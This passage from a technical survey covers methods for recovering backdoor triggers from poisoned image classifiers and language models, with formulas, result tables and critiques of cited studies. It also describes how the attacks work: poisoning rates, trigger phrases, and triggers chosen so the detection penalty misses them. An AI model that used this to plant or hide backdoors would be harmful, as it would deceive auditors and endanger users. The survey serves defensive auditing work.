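CEPA returns a shift $\mu$ in the network's internal features, which the auditor cannot add to a picture directly. For a new image $x$, Li and colleagues therefore use gradient descent to find a pixel change that produces the shift:

$$\hat\delta_x=\arg\min_{\delta}\;\lVert h(x+\delta)-(h(x)+\mu)\rVert^2+\nu\lVert\delta\rVert^2 .$$

The first term is zero when the features of the changed image equal the original features plus $\mu$. The second term would keep the change small, but Li and colleagues set its weight $\nu$ to zero. The target class does not appear in the formula, so if the network assigns the changed image to that class, it does so because of $\mu$.

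The table shows the percentage of images that each kind of change sent to the target class. The last column gives the results for the changes that CEPA's original search found for the auditor's own images.

| Trigger | Real trigger | Change recovered from $\mu$, new images | Change from the search, auditor's images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 95.7 | 91.1 | 92.2 |
| Blend | 91.5 | 88.9 | 93.3 |
| Warp (WaNet) | 97.3 | 81.1 | 96.7 |
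| Chessboard | 96.9 | 93.3 | 91.1 |

The recovered change is almost as effective as the real trigger except for the warp, where it is 16 percentage points less effective. A warp changes each picture according to its edges, so one average shift may not capture it well.

Li and colleagues describe a test on 900 new images, 100 from each source class. But all four results for the new images are exact multiples of 1/90 (82, 80, 73 and 84 out of 90), so they may come from only 90 images. With so few images, chance could explain the gaps for the patch, the blend and the chessboard, though not for the warp.

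The test also lacks a control. The auditor optimises a separate change for every image, with no limit on its size, which can produce many different feature shifts. Li and colleagues do not report how often the shift for a clean class would send new images to that class. If it did so 90% of the time, the high figures in the table would be weak evidence that $\mu$ represents the backdoor.

For the patch, Li and colleagues also compared the recovered change with the real trigger by eye. The largest changes were at the patch's true location, in the lower right of the picture, but they looked different from the patch, and smaller changes covered the rest of the image. Part of the difference may come from how the result is displayed. A patch replaces the pixels beneath it, so the average change over many pictures is the patch minus the average background, and a plot of that average would look wrong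 even if the recovery were perfect. To see the patch itself, an auditor can look at that region of the altered picture $x+\delta_x$. In Li and colleagues' example, however, the altered picture also differed visibly from the picture with the real patch.

### SmoothInv and recovery from a single image

SmoothInv, the method that Sun and Kolter presented in 2023, aims for a pattern that resembles the trigger and needs only one clean image for the search. An ordinary search on one image tends to produce adversarial noise with no recognisable structure. SmoothInv avoids this by first making the network harder to fool. It replaces the network's class probabilities $F(x)$ with an average over noisy copies of the image:

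$$G(x)=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}F(x+e_i),\qquad e_i\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2 I).$$

Each $e_i$ is random noise of strength $\sigma$. Sun and Kolter used 40 noisy copies, although ten were usually enough. They then searched for a change $p$ that minimises $-\log G_t(x+p)$ while keeping the L2 norm of $p$ below a fixed limit. The search started at zero and took 400 gradient steps, without a mask or a penalty.

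Adversarial noise often depends on the exact pixel values of one image, so it differs between noisy copies of that image. Averaging over the copies largely cancels these differing changes and strengthens any change that works in every copy. A trigger is probably one such change, because the network learned to respond to it on many pictures. The noisy copies thus partly replace the group of images that the additive search needs.

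The smoothed network does not have to remain a good classifier. For a nine-pixel trigger, noise of strength 0.25 left the network unable to classify most clean images, but the trigger still worked on 94.9% of images. Sun and Kolter also tried using a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to remove the noise from each copy. This preserved more accuracy on clean images but produced less effective patterns.

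The tests covered four backdoored networks, with searches starting from ten clean images for each. The table shows average attack success rates in percent for SmoothInv without the diffusion model, for the same search on the unsmoothed network, and for Neural Cleanse with a single image.

| Real trigger | Real trigger's success | SmoothInv | Without smoothing | Neural Cleanse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
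| Polygon on the main object | 100 | 88.0 | 36.0 | 12.2 |
| Coloured 30-by-30 square, random position | 54.0 | 88.2 | 54.0 | 16.0 |
| Nine pixels, top left | 99.3 | 99.5 | 84.1 | 0 |
| One pixel, top left | 79.7 | 99.5 | 84.9 | 0 |

For the polygon, SmoothInv produced a concentrated green area on the main object, matching the real trigger's colour and position. For the coloured square, it produced small, separate patches of red, green and blue in varying places. For the two smallest triggers, it found the right corner and a similar contrast between white pixels and their neighbours, but not the exact pattern. It also found the right location when the starting image had a busy background in that corner or no content at all. Sun and Kolter judged these resemblances by eye and gave no similarity scores.

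The size of a SmoothInv pattern does not indicate the size of the real trigger, because the auditor sets the limit on the pattern's norm. Sun and Kolter tried limits of 5 and 10. The one-pixel trigger had an average norm of 1.04 and the polygon trigger 47.5, so the search could return a pattern much larger than the one-pixel trigger but could not reproduce the polygon. The larger norm allowed probably helps explain why the recovered pattern outperformed the one-pixel trigger.

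In practice, an auditor also needs more than one clean image. Sun and Kolter ran the search with eight combinations of noise strength and size limit and kept the most effective pattern, which they could identify only by testing them all on other images.

SmoothInv's developers then tried to defeat their own method by training a network to classify triggered images correctly when noise was present. This reduced the nine-pixel trigger's success rate from 99.3% to 92.6%, but SmoothInv's patterns still worked 88.8% of the time. All these tests used patch triggers. The method does not extend to warps or photo filters, probably because a change with a limited L2 norm represents them poorly.

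### Different patterns that activate one backdoor

A recovered pattern can differ from the real trigger and work better than it, so a poor match doesn't mean the recovery failed. Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026), in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, call such patterns alternative triggers and argue that backdoor training inevitably produces them. A network compresses its input, so many different pixel changes can lead to the same internal features.

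Counting dimensions supports part of this argument. The ResNet-18 in their CIFAR-10 tests reduces 3,072 pixel values to 512 features before its final layer, so for any one image, very small pixel changes in at least 2,560 independent directions leave those features the same. Adding such a change to the trigger gives a different pattern with the same effect on that image. A pattern that has to produce a given feature shift on many images is much more constrained, since six images already impose 3,072 conditions, as many as there are pixel values. Other patterns that work across many images may still exist, because a pattern can move images to the target class without reproducing every feature, but the dimension count does not guarantee them.

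Abad and colleagues searched for alternatives in backdoored networks. They first subtract the average features of clean images from those of triggered images and scale the result to length 1. Call this backdoor direction $d$. When they moved the features of clean images along $d$ in a network with a patch backdoor, the average probability of the target class rose from about 7% to about 90% by the time the features had covered 60% of the distance to their triggered values. For each clean image, they then look for an altered version $x'$ that maximises

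$$\log p(t\mid x')+\beta\,h(x')\cdot d,$$

where $\beta$ sets the weight of the backdoor direction and no pixel value may change by more than a fixed amount. With a limit of 32/255, the altered images reached the target class 99.8% of the time in a CIFAR-10 network with a patch backdoor and 100% of the time in one with a warping backdoor. The real triggers succeeded 97.3% and 60.3% of the time.

These figures do not show that the altered images use the backdoor. The search computes a separate change for each image, as an ordinary adversarial attack does. Such an attack succeeded 98.2% of the time on the patch network without guidance from $d$, with a limit of only 8/255. Unpoisoned networks are usually vulnerable to these attacks too, and Abad and colleagues do not report the same test on clean networks. They find that the guided changes align more closely with $d$, but the formula rewards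 that alignment. An auditor also could not run this search, because calculating $d$ requires the real trigger.

The evidence that the alternatives look different from the trigger is also indirect. Abad and colleagues report an SSIM of 0.94 between clean images and those with the real patch, and about 0.25 between clean images and those with the alternatives, but they do not compare the patch with the alternatives directly. They acknowledge that a single alternative trigger that works on many images would be stronger evidence, and leave this to future work.

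Patterns shared by many images provide better support. Xiang and colleagues' change around a single pixel is one example. Another comes from *DeBackdoor*, which includes tests on LIRA, an attack that generates different faint noise for every image. In networks with this backdoor, a search for one fixed pattern averaged 75% on CIFAR-10, 93% on traffic signs and 99% on handwritten digits, measured by a smoothed version of the attack success rate. Clean networks scored between 10% and 16%. The attacker never used a fixed pattern, so training for the varying trigger seems to have created one as a by-product.

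An attacker can prevent at least some other patterns from substituting for the trigger. In *What Response Marginals Miss*, Hwang and Seok (2026) trained CIFAR-10 networks on up to 48 black-and-white patches, each 4 by 4 pixels and placed in the same corner. Each network had to assign images with one chosen patch to the target class and images with the other patches to other classes. The chosen patch worked on at least 99.97% of test images, while no other patch reached 90%, even though some patches differed from each other in only six of their 16 pixels. They tested only these patches, so other patterns might still have activated the backdoors.

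### Is any working pattern good enough?

Hwang and Seok define functional recovery so that the planted trigger has no special status. Let $Z$ be the set of candidate triggers that the defender allows, and let $T_z(X)$ be a random image $X$ from outside the target class after the defender applies candidate $z$. The candidates that count as a success are

$$\mathcal F_\tau(f)=\{z\in Z:\;P\big(f(T_z(X))=t\big)\ge\tau\}.$$

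The defender succeeds by returning any pattern in this set. With $\tau=0.9$, for example, a pattern that works on 90% of images counts as correct, whatever it looks like.

Alternative triggers make this task easier. Suppose a defender picks candidates at random and tests each on fresh images. Let $\rho$ be the share of candidates that work, $\delta$ the acceptable probability of failure, and $\eta$ the smallest gap between any candidate's success rate and the threshold $\tau$. Hwang and Seok show that it is enough to test

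$$L=\left\lceil\frac1\rho\ln\frac2\delta\right\rceil\text{ candidates on }\;r=\left\lceil\frac1{2\eta^2}\ln\frac{4L}\delta\right\rceil\text{ images each.}$$

If $\delta=0.05$, $\eta=0.1$ and one candidate in 100 works, this takes 369 candidates with 515 images each, or about 190,000 queries to the network. If one in ten works, it takes 37 candidates with 400 images each, or 14,800 queries.

A defender who chooses each query based on earlier answers can do much better, but the number of working triggers does not determine how much better. Hwang and Seok compare two families of 48 possible networks. Every candidate has the same success rate in both families, and each query returns the same mix of labels across the family. The families differ in which networks return which labels. A wrong label can rule out about half of the remaining networks in the fast family, but may rule out only one in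 the slow family. The table shows how many queries the best strategy needs in the worst case.

| What the defender sees | One working trigger per network | Two working triggers per network |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted labels, fast family | 5 | 4 |
| Predicted labels, slow family | 15 | 8 |
| Only whether the label is the target, either family | 47 | 23 |

A second working trigger roughly halves the largest counts, because the defender no longer has to identify the exact network. These counts assume that the defender has a complete list of candidate triggers and possible networks, and sees only the predicted labels. They do not apply directly to an auditor who has the weights and can use gradients.

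Functional recovery seems the more sensible goal when deciding whether a network is safe to use, because anyone who discovers a working pattern can exploit it, even if the attacker used a different one. The search on the four-pixel trigger identified the right classes and found a change that activates the backdoor, so it would be odd to call it a failure. Abad and colleagues conclude that detection is easier than people assumed, since a defender doesn't have to find the original trigger.

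But functional recovery alone cannot show that anyone attacked the network. If $Z$ is broad enough, it includes pasting a picture of the target class over the whole input, which works on any accurate classifier. Natural triggers in clean networks can also meet the definition. An auditor therefore has to limit the candidates and compare the result with those for other classes, as the size tests do.

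Resemblance matters more when the auditor wants to know what the attacker did. If a recovered pattern changes only the area around one pixel, the auditor can't tell from it that poisoned images contain three other altered pixels. For networks with several triggers, one version of the method in *Identifying Physically Realizable Triggers for Backdoored Face Recognition Networks* often failed to include the right trigger among its five best candidates, but the patterns it returned still had an average success rate of 88.55%. An investigator who used those patterns to identify the attacker's sunglasses or hat would often look for the wrong object.

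### Checks when the real trigger is unknown

An auditor can first test the recovered pattern, along with patterns recovered for other classes, on fresh clean images. Sun and Kolter found that, within a reasonable range of sizes, patterns for the true target class worked on other images while patterns for ordinary classes barely did. The number of images limits the test's precision. By Hoeffding's inequality, which Hwang and Seok also use, 185 random images are enough to estimate a success rate to within ten percentage points with 95% confidence, while 90 images give a margin of about 14 points. For CEPA, the auditor should map the shifts of several classes back to new images, which would supply the missing control.

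Repeating the search with different clean images or starting points shows whether the pattern is stable. *Your Neighbors Know* (2026) describes a suitable comparison for decentralised learning, in which many participants train models together without a central server. It averages the colour values at each pixel of each recovered trigger, keeps only the $k$ strongest pixels and compares the resulting maps by SSIM. Removing the weaker pixels keeps the score from depending on how densely a search filled the image. With additive patterns, the auditor should average absolute values, because increases and decreases in different colours could otherwise cancel. Close agreement suggests that the pattern depends on the network and not on the particular images, but a natural trigger could also recur. Disagreement does not rule out a backdoor either. For example, SmoothInv found scattered patches for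 the coloured square.

The auditor can also alter the pattern to see when it stops working. Scaling it up and down shows how the success rate depends on size, and rounding the altered image to whole brightness levels shows whether the pattern would survive in a file. Removing weak pixels shows which part of the pattern matters. If the pattern fails when the auditor moves it by a pixel or two, that suggests a trigger that always had the same position in training. A pattern that works in any position could be a natural feature or a trigger whose position the attacker varied.

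The pattern's position relative to the main object can also help distinguish a real trigger from a natural feature. For clean networks that recognise handwritten digits, the search in *DeBackdoor* mostly placed its patches, which could be as large as 10 by 10 pixels in a 28 by 28 image, in the centre, where they could overwrite the digit. For backdoored digit networks, every wrong guess about the target class was 8, because small additions can make other digits look like an 8. An auditor should suspect a natural feature if the pattern covers the object or adds part of the target class's shape.

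Finally, the auditor can repeat the search with the penalty that Yang and colleagues use to discourage ordinary features of the target class. If the first pattern is based on a trigger, the penalty should raise the required norm only slightly, as in the earlier example with three features. A large increase suggests that the pattern relied on class features, but it does not prove that the network is clean, since an attacker can build a trigger from those same features.

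## Recovering trigger words from language models

Gradient descent cannot adjust a text trigger the way it adjusts pixel values, because text consists of discrete tokens, and a token such as "tell" cannot be changed by a small amount. Trying every trigger is not feasible either, because a vocabulary of about 150,000 tokens allows over three quadrillion three-token triggers. *CSO-LLM*, the June 2026 version of class subspace orthogonalization (CSO) for language models, searches only about 58,000 English tokens, which still allow 195 trillion three-token triggers.

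The other problem is that many ordinary words act like triggers, which more computing power would not solve. Suppose a model labels film reviews as positive or negative. Adding "magnificent" to a negative review makes the label "positive" more likely, with or without a backdoor, so a search for words that change the model's answer will rank it highly. An attacker would probably avoid this word, though, because it looks out of place in a negative review and a simple filter can catch it.

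### How sentiment words hide the trigger

The CSO-LLM paper demonstrates the problem on Flan-T5-small, a language model fine-tuned on film reviews. In the training data, 0.5% of the negative reviews had the phrase "Tell me seriously." added and were labelled positive. After fine-tuning, the model labelled every negative test review as positive when the phrase was added.

Let $x$ be a review, $i$ the instruction that asks for its sentiment, and $z$ a candidate trigger placed after them. For a suspected target class $t$, the basic score is

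$$M_t(z)=\frac{1}{|D_{-t}|}\sum_{x\in D_{-t}}\Big(p(s_x\mid x,i,z)-p(t\mid x,i,z)\Big),$$

where $D_{-t}$ contains the auditor's clean examples from all other classes and $s_x$ is the true class of $x$. The score is 1 if the model is certain of the true class and −1 if it is certain of the target, so a good trigger has a low score.

Among roughly 30,000 single tokens, "seriously" ranks 830th by this score. It has little effect without the rest of the phrase, and the model still favours the true class by 0.798 on average. The full phrase scores −0.988, but it ranks 1,892nd among the three-token candidates because combinations of positive words score even lower. The best of these, "rolls deeply eficient", scores −0.999. ("eficient" is a token in the model's vocabulary.) Three positive words reach −0.997 in a clean model, so the score cannot be used to tell whether a model has a backdoor.

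Excluding positive words in advance is difficult. One could use the poisoned model to classify each word by itself and drop those it labels positive with high confidence, but this would probably remove the trigger too, because the model gives "seriously" a probability of at least 0.98 of being positive. In a September 2025 forerunner of CSO-LLM, Li and colleagues used the foundation model from before fine-tuning to exclude 3,088 tokens as too positive. Some positive words from other languages still got through, and an auditor may not have the original foundation model.

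### A penalty on movement towards the target class

CSO-LLM instead penalises candidates that act through the target class's ordinary features. Let $h_x$ be the vector that a chosen internal layer computes at the last token of the prompt for example $x$, and $h_{x,z}$ the same vector once the candidate $z$ is part of the prompt. The penalty averages a cosine similarity over every pair of a source example $x$ and a target example $x'$:

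$$C_t(z)=\operatorname{mean}_{x,\,x'}\;\cos\big(h_{x,z}-h_x,\;h_{x'}-h_x\big).$$

The first difference is the shift the candidate causes in a source example's features. The second is the shift that would turn those features into those of a clean target example. "Magnificent" should make a negative review look more like a positive one inside the network, so the two shifts point in similar directions and the cosine is high. For "Tell me seriously", most of the cosines were slightly below zero.

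The search minimises $J_t(z)=M_t(z)+\lambda C_t(z)$. The table shows what this did to the ranking of single tokens for the positive class, with $\lambda=50$.

| Token | $M_t$ | $C_t$ | Rank by $M_t$ | Rank by $J_t$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective | 0.241 | 0.327 | 1 | 2,354 |
| adept | 0.371 | 0.368 | 3 | 4,350 |
| MUST | 0.422 | 0.213 | 5 | 724 |
| empowered | 0.424 | 0.389 | 6 | 6,854 |
| infectious | 0.437 | 0.238 | 7 | 554 |
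| seriously | 0.798 | 0.100 | 830 | 2 |

The penalty moves "seriously" from 830th place to second. This improvement is mostly due to $C_t$, because two candidates can differ by at most 2 in $M_t$, and with $\lambda=50$ a difference of only 0.04 in the average cosine has the same effect. The published figures also contain an error, because "MUST" has a lower $M_t$ and a lower $C_t$ than "infectious" and should rank higher for any positive $\lambda$, but it ranks 170 places lower.

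The image version of CSO measured how similar the triggered features were to the target class's features, without subtracting the source example's features. In CSO-LLM, a penalty closer to that one, which compares the candidate's shift with $h_{x'}$ itself, worked much less well. A candidate shifts an example from its existing position, so the direction from source to target describes an ordinary change of class better than the direction from the origin to the target does.

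### Building a trigger token by token

The discrete search applies this score to real tokens:

1. Score every single token and keep the best 20.
2. Extend each of these with every token in the vocabulary, trying the different orders, and keep the best 20 results.
3. Repeat step 2 until the score improves by less than 5%.
4. Average the margins $-M_t$ of the five best sequences, and do the same for every other class.

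A search for triggers of up to three tokens takes about 101 times as long as scoring the vocabulary once, according to the developers' running-time formula. With a vocabulary of 58,000 tokens, the search scores about 5.9 million candidates per class, compared with 195 trillion if it tried every three-token sequence.

The search saves time only if part of the trigger scores well without the rest. If "seriously" had stayed at rank 830, the auditor would have had to keep at least 830 sequences at each step, which would take about 41 times as long. An attacker could exploit this by training the model to ignore incomplete triggers. CSO-LLM's tests did not include SHIP, a known attack that does this with four nonsense words that work only in the right order.

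To decide whether a model has a backdoor, the auditor uses the margin without the penalty, since the penalty is meant to keep ordinary words out of the search. If the model has five or more classes, the auditor applies the order-statistic test used for image classifiers. If it has fewer, the auditor concludes that the model has a backdoor when the margin is above 0.9.

### Appending vectors to the prompt

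The continuous search optimises vectors instead of choosing tokens from the vocabulary. Before a language model processes a prompt, it turns each token into a vector called an embedding, and embeddings can change in small steps. The auditor appends a new vector to the embeddings of every clean prompt, starts it at zero and adjusts it by gradient descent to minimise the same penalised score. The auditor then appends another, and stops when a further vector no longer lowers the score much.

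Appending is not the same as adding a perturbation. In $x+v$, the input keeps its size and $v$ can change every value in it. Here the prompt's own embeddings stay as they were and the prompt becomes longer:

$$\big[e_1,\dots,e_n\big]\;\longrightarrow\;\big[e_1,\dots,e_n,\,v_1,\dots,v_Q\big].$$

The new vectors influence the answer because the network's attention layers combine information from different positions. Even a zero vector, which would change nothing in an additive search, adds a position to the prompt. I-PT-RED measures how large a perturbation must be to move most examples, whereas this search measures how confident the vectors can make the model, with no limit on their size. In both searches, one change has to work on many examples.

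The continuous search can detect a backdoor but cannot recover its trigger words, because the vectors it produces need not match the embeddings of real tokens. The developers suspect that the lack of this constraint also makes it slightly less accurate than the discrete search.

Both searches need a layer and a value for $\lambda$. To choose them, the auditor makes 20 copies of the suspect model, fine-tunes ten on clean examples, and plants a known backdoor with the trigger "nb cf" in the other ten. The best $\lambda$ detects the most planted backdoors while flagging fewer than 10% of the clean copies. This requires no outside models, but if the suspect model is backdoored, its "clean" copies may well be too, and a correct alarm on one of them would count as a false alarm. The results suggest this did little harm in practice.

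### Detection and recovery results

The main test used Qwen3-4B, an open model with four billion parameters, fine-tuned to sort questions from Yahoo! Answers into seven topics. The researchers planted the trigger "Tell me seriously" either by a clean-label attack or by mislabelling questions from other topics. They trained ten backdoored models for each type of attack and ten clean models. A detection counted only if the method identified the right target.

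Recovery is measured by token recall, the share of the true trigger's tokens that appear in the recovered one. Ten models with a three-token trigger each have 30 trigger tokens in total. In each pair of figures, the first is for the clean-label attack.

| Method | Backdoored models found, of 10 | Clean models flagged, of 10 | Trigger tokens recovered, of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrete search | 10 and 9 | 1 | 25 and 30 |
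| Continuous search | 8 and 8 | 2 | not applicable |
| Discrete search, no penalty | 0 and 0 | 10 | 5 and 8 |
| Discrete search, penalty from the origin | 3 and 3 | 5 | 12 and 10 |
| DBS | 2 and 5 | 9 | 0 and 1 |
| PICCOLO | 1 and 0 | 0 | 2 and 1 |

Without the penalty, the search flagged every clean model and never identified the right target in a backdoored one. But the search found "mb", a trigger of one rare token, in all 20 models with or without the penalty.

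DBS and PICCOLO are earlier methods that also replace tokens with continuous values. In DBS, each position of the trigger holds a weighted mixture of tokens. A temperature controls the weights, as in *L-RED*, and DBS lowers it until one token dominates. If the search gets stuck on a poor solution, DBS raises the temperature again. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2022) tested DBS on over 1,600 models in *Constrained Optimization with Dynamic Bound-scaling for Effective NLP Backdoor Defense*. PICCOLO works with the embeddings themselves.

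Both methods did poorly on the seven topics, but PICCOLO did well on film reviews with two classes. On the smaller Qwen3-0.6B, PICCOLO detected seven to ten of the ten backdoored models in every setting, with no false alarms, while CSO-LLM detected eight to ten, with one false alarm. PICCOLO was better at detecting backdoors than at recovering triggers, finding at most 4 of 30 trigger tokens on that model. Both methods may have been at a disadvantage because CSO-LLM's developers had to adapt them to newer models.

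CSO-LLM's false alarms were fairly consistent across four models and two datasets. Of 80 clean models, the discrete search flagged 5 and the continuous search flagged 10. In the same settings, the discrete search recovered 22 to 30 of the 30 tokens.

The comparison figures for recovery without the penalty are less reliable. The same results, 5 and 8 of 30, appear for three combinations of model and dataset, as do the results for the other penalty, 12 and 10. This repetition looks like a copying error. The conclusion probably still holds, because the search without the penalty recovered no more than 15 of 30 tokens in any setting.

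Token recall is also a generous measure. It ignores token order and extra words, and it does not show how many triggers the search recovered completely. If 25 of 30 tokens are correct, between five and eight of ten triggers could be complete.

The continuous search took 20 minutes on one graphics card with Qwen3-0.6B and two classes, and the discrete search took 1,400 minutes (over 23 hours). DBS took 8 minutes and PICCOLO took 60. The discrete search's time is proportional to the number of classes, so seven classes would take over three days even on this small model. Choosing $\lambda$ would add about 400 minutes for each value tried, which is the time needed to run the continuous search on all 20 copies.

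### Fixed answers and positive triggers

Both searches assume that the model chooses from a fixed set of answers, each a single token such as "positive". They cannot calculate a margin without such a set. The developers expect that a small change, multiplying the probabilities of an answer's tokens, would extend the searches to longer fixed answers, but they leave free text to future work.

An attacker can also make the trigger from words that the penalty suppresses. When the trigger was "magnificent" and the target was "positive", the discrete search still found all ten backdoored models and the continuous search found eight. Neither search found any of them when the trigger was "fabulous magnificent".

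The developers argue that this attack is no longer stealthy. When they replaced the trigger with other positive words, such as "outstanding" and "delightful", half of the words succeeded at least 42% of the time and the best succeeded 73% of the time. For models with the "Tell me seriously" backdoor, the figures were 13% and 34%. A filter called ONION, which removes words that make a sentence less natural, also caught both trigger words but reduced clean accuracy by 4%. These points are reasonable, but the filter works only once the model is in use. An auditor who relied on CSO-LLM before then would still have approved the model.

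### Backdoors that lengthen responses

*LLM Trojans that Increase Response Lengths and Cost* (Li, Yang and colleagues, October 2026) extended the discrete search to a backdoor that has no target answer. The backdoor is meant to waste money by making responses longer, since providers often charge for each token a model writes. The researchers fine-tuned four models to summarise documents either "tersely" or "verbosely". In 2% of the examples that asked for a terse summary, they added a trigger and supplied a long summary. With the trigger "Tell me seriously" or "seriously", summaries of court cases became 6.2 to 7.3 times as long. Summaries of news articles became 1.6 to 2.3 times as long.

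To find such a trigger, the auditor replaces the margin with the average increase in length:

$$\Delta L(z)=\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N}\Big(\big|F(x_j,z)\big|-\ell_j\Big).$$

Here $|F(x_j,z)|$ is the number of tokens the model writes for document $x_j$ when the instruction contains $z$, and $\ell_j$ is the length of a terse reference summary. The search maximises $\Delta L$ minus $\lambda$ times a penalty like the earlier one, with terse examples as the source class and verbose examples as the target. The penalty is necessary because words such as "Expanded" and "Detailed" lengthen the responses of clean models too. In one model, these words ranked highest without the penalty, and "seriously" ranked 150th. Adding the penalty raised "seriously" to seventh, behind tokens such as "Csv" and "updatedAt".

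The search recovered 24 to 30 of 30 trigger tokens for "Tell me seriously", depending on the model and dataset, compared with 7 to 19 without the penalty. It detected at least eight of ten backdoored models in every setting but also flagged 13 of 80 clean ones. Without the penalty, it detected every backdoored model and flagged 66 of the 80 clean ones.

The researchers also tried a trigger whose wording suggests the opposite of its effect. They replaced "Tersely summarize" with "Briefly summarize" in the poisoned examples, and the model learned to give long answers to "Briefly summarize" requests. The effect spread to similar words such as "succinctly", so users could easily set it off by accident. Across the four models, the penalised search recovered 14 to 19 of this trigger's 20 tokens, while the search without the penalty recovered none.

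This loosens the requirement for fixed answers, since the model can write any summary. But the auditor still has to decide in advance which property of the response to measure, and needs clean examples from both ends of its range. Li and colleagues used 150 terse and 150 verbose examples. Some other properties could probably replace length, but the method cannot search for an unspecified change in behaviour. It is also slow, because the model has to write a summary for every candidate and document. Scoring the English vocabulary once takes 7 to 20 minutes, and a full audit, including the choice of settings, takes about 261 times as long. That is at least 30 hours for the smallest model.

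### Other searches for language-model triggers

Some methods don't require the auditor to specify a target answer during the search. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, exploit language models' tendency to memorise training data. They give the model only the marker that opens a user's turn and let it continue in 510 different ways. Backdoored models often reproduce poisoned examples, including the trigger. The program collects fragments that recur in this output and looks for those that change the model's behaviour in characteristic ways, such as making its next words much more predictable.

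Bullwinkel and colleagues' method found 36 of 41 models with a backdoor that produces a fixed sentence, and five of six with one that inserts security flaws into code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so few models the actual rate could be as high as 21%. Its final check used one measure for fixed sentences and another for insecure code, so other backdoor behaviours would need their own measures.

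The approach also fails if the poisoned text does not leak. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a test on a backdoor triggered by obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Only one of 512 texts sampled from the model was related to the subject. The sampling was simpler than in the original method, but a trigger that can be worded in many ways probably leaves fewer repeated fragments to find.

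Another approach trains the backdoored model to output its own trigger. In *From Poisoned to Aware*, Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025) prompt the model for a suspected trigger, add the suggestion to ten prompts, and reward the model according to how often the backdoor effect appears and how short the suggestion is. They measured the overlap between the true trigger and the closest of five suggestions. Unlike token recall, this measure penalizes extra words. Across five kinds of backdoor, the overlap rose from almost zero to between 0.54 and 1.

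These scores come from an easier setting than CSO-LLM's. The defender has to know what the backdoor does. The reward training also worked only after an extra round of fine-tuning on the poisoned data with questions and answers reversed, which an auditor without the training set could not do. *BadLLM-TG* (2026), which trains a second language model to write triggers, also needs the training set.

Knowing a backdoor's effect is not always enough to recover its trigger. Qin, Hua and colleagues looked for triggers defined by a meaning rather than a particular phrase, such as any sign that the year is 2028. They started from the backdoored action and searched for changes inside the model that would produce it. The search worked for toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

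As with images, a recovered phrase can differ from the attacker's and still work. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that a single token from a longer trigger activated the backdoor about half the time in one small model, while another model responded less to partial triggers. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that entirely different words can also set off a backdoor. Researchers disagree about how to count these alternative triggers. *ToxScreen* (2026), which tests about 24,000 tokens one by one, counts any working token other than the planted one as a false positive, whereas Bullwinkel and colleagues counted a model as detected even when the working trigger looked nothing like the original.

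## Using a recovered pattern to clean data and repair models

After detecting a backdoor, an auditor can discard the model, delete the poisoned images from the training data, retrain the model to ignore the trigger, or keep the model and screen its inputs. Discarding is the safest choice if a replacement exists. It requires only deciding that the model has a backdoor, though a false alarm then means losing a good model. The other three options use the recovered pattern, which must match the real trigger most closely when it is used to delete poisoned images.

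### Deleting poisoned training images

The auditor rarely has the training data, but the developer usually does. The method in *Reverse Engineering Imperceptible Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* is meant for a developer who has the data but doesn't know whether any of it is clean:

1. Train a network on the suspect data.
2. For each pair of classes $s$ and $t$, search for a small vector $v$ that moves images labelled $s$ into class $t$ when added, and moves images labelled $t$ out of that class when subtracted.
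3. Apply the order-statistic test to the sizes of the vectors, and stop if it finds no backdoor.
4. Subtract the recovered vector from every training image labelled with the suspected target class. Delete the images that the network then assigns to another class.
5. Train a new network on the remaining images.

Without its trigger, an automobile labelled "truck" looks like an automobile to the network again, while a real truck should still look like a truck after such a small change. The search maximises

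$$\frac{1}{|D_t|}\sum_{x\in D_t}\log\big(1-p(t\mid[x-v]_c)\big)+\lambda\,\frac{1}{|D_s|}\sum_{x\in D_s}\log p(t\mid[x+v]_c),$$

where $D_s$ and $D_t$ are the training images labelled $s$ and $t$, and $\lambda$ is 1. It stops once 95% of the images in $D_s$ have moved to $t$. The second term does the same job as the original I-PT-RED objective, and the first favours vectors that cancel the trigger.

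In 2020, Xiang, Miller and Kesidis tested this on 18 attacks on CIFAR-10, using six faint additive patterns with one, three or nine source classes. On both network designs they tried, the method detected every attack and identified the correct target class. It raised one false alarm on 12 clean networks. It deleted 83% to 100% of the poisoned images, along with up to 20.9% of the clean images in the target class. After retraining, the attack success rate was at most 4.9%, and accuracy on clean images did not noticeably fall. Even when a fifth of the clean truck images were deleted, the retrained network scored 90.2%, compared with 90.4% for a network trained on clean data. However, all six patterns suited an additive search. The method cannot delete anything if the search misses the backdoor, and I-PT-RED later missed many backdoors that used patches or warps.

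The same researchers also tried subtracting vectors found with the original I-PT-RED objective. These vectors caused clean source-class images to be classified as the target class, but most of them identified poisoned images poorly. The table shows the percentage of poisoned images deleted for attacks with one source class.

| Trigger | Original objective | With the subtraction term |
|---|---|---|
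| Chessboard | 0 | 94.8 |
| Every fourth pixel | 63.0 | 97.2 |
| Cross | 3.8 | 95.6 |
| Square | 43.8 | 92.8 |
| Four pixels | 58.4 | 83.0 |
| L shape | 96.0 | 98.6 |

The original search recovered only a few patches of the chessboard pattern. Adding those patches activates the backdoor, but subtracting them leaves the rest of the chessboard, which still activates it. Subtracting a pattern that is too faint also leaves too much of the trigger behind. Subtracting the faint chessboard recovered earlier from the trigger of norm 1.2 would leave about 11 times what is needed to activate the backdoor.

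Subtracting the vector only has to cancel what the network responds to, which may be less than the whole trigger. With the subtraction term, the search recovered only one pixel of the four-pixel trigger, but this was enough to identify 83% of the poisoned images. The network had mainly learned that pixel, which by itself sent 99% of test images from the source class to the target.

### Fine-tuning on correctly labelled triggers

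An auditor without the training data can add the recovered pattern $\hat v$ to clean images, keep their correct labels, and continue training:

$$\min_\theta\sum_{(x,y)\in D}\Big[\ell\big(f_\theta(x),y\big)+\ell\big(f_\theta([x+\hat v]_c),y\big)\Big].$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's weights and $D$ for the auditor's clean images. The first term preserves ordinary accuracy, and the second trains the network to classify an image the same way when the pattern is added.

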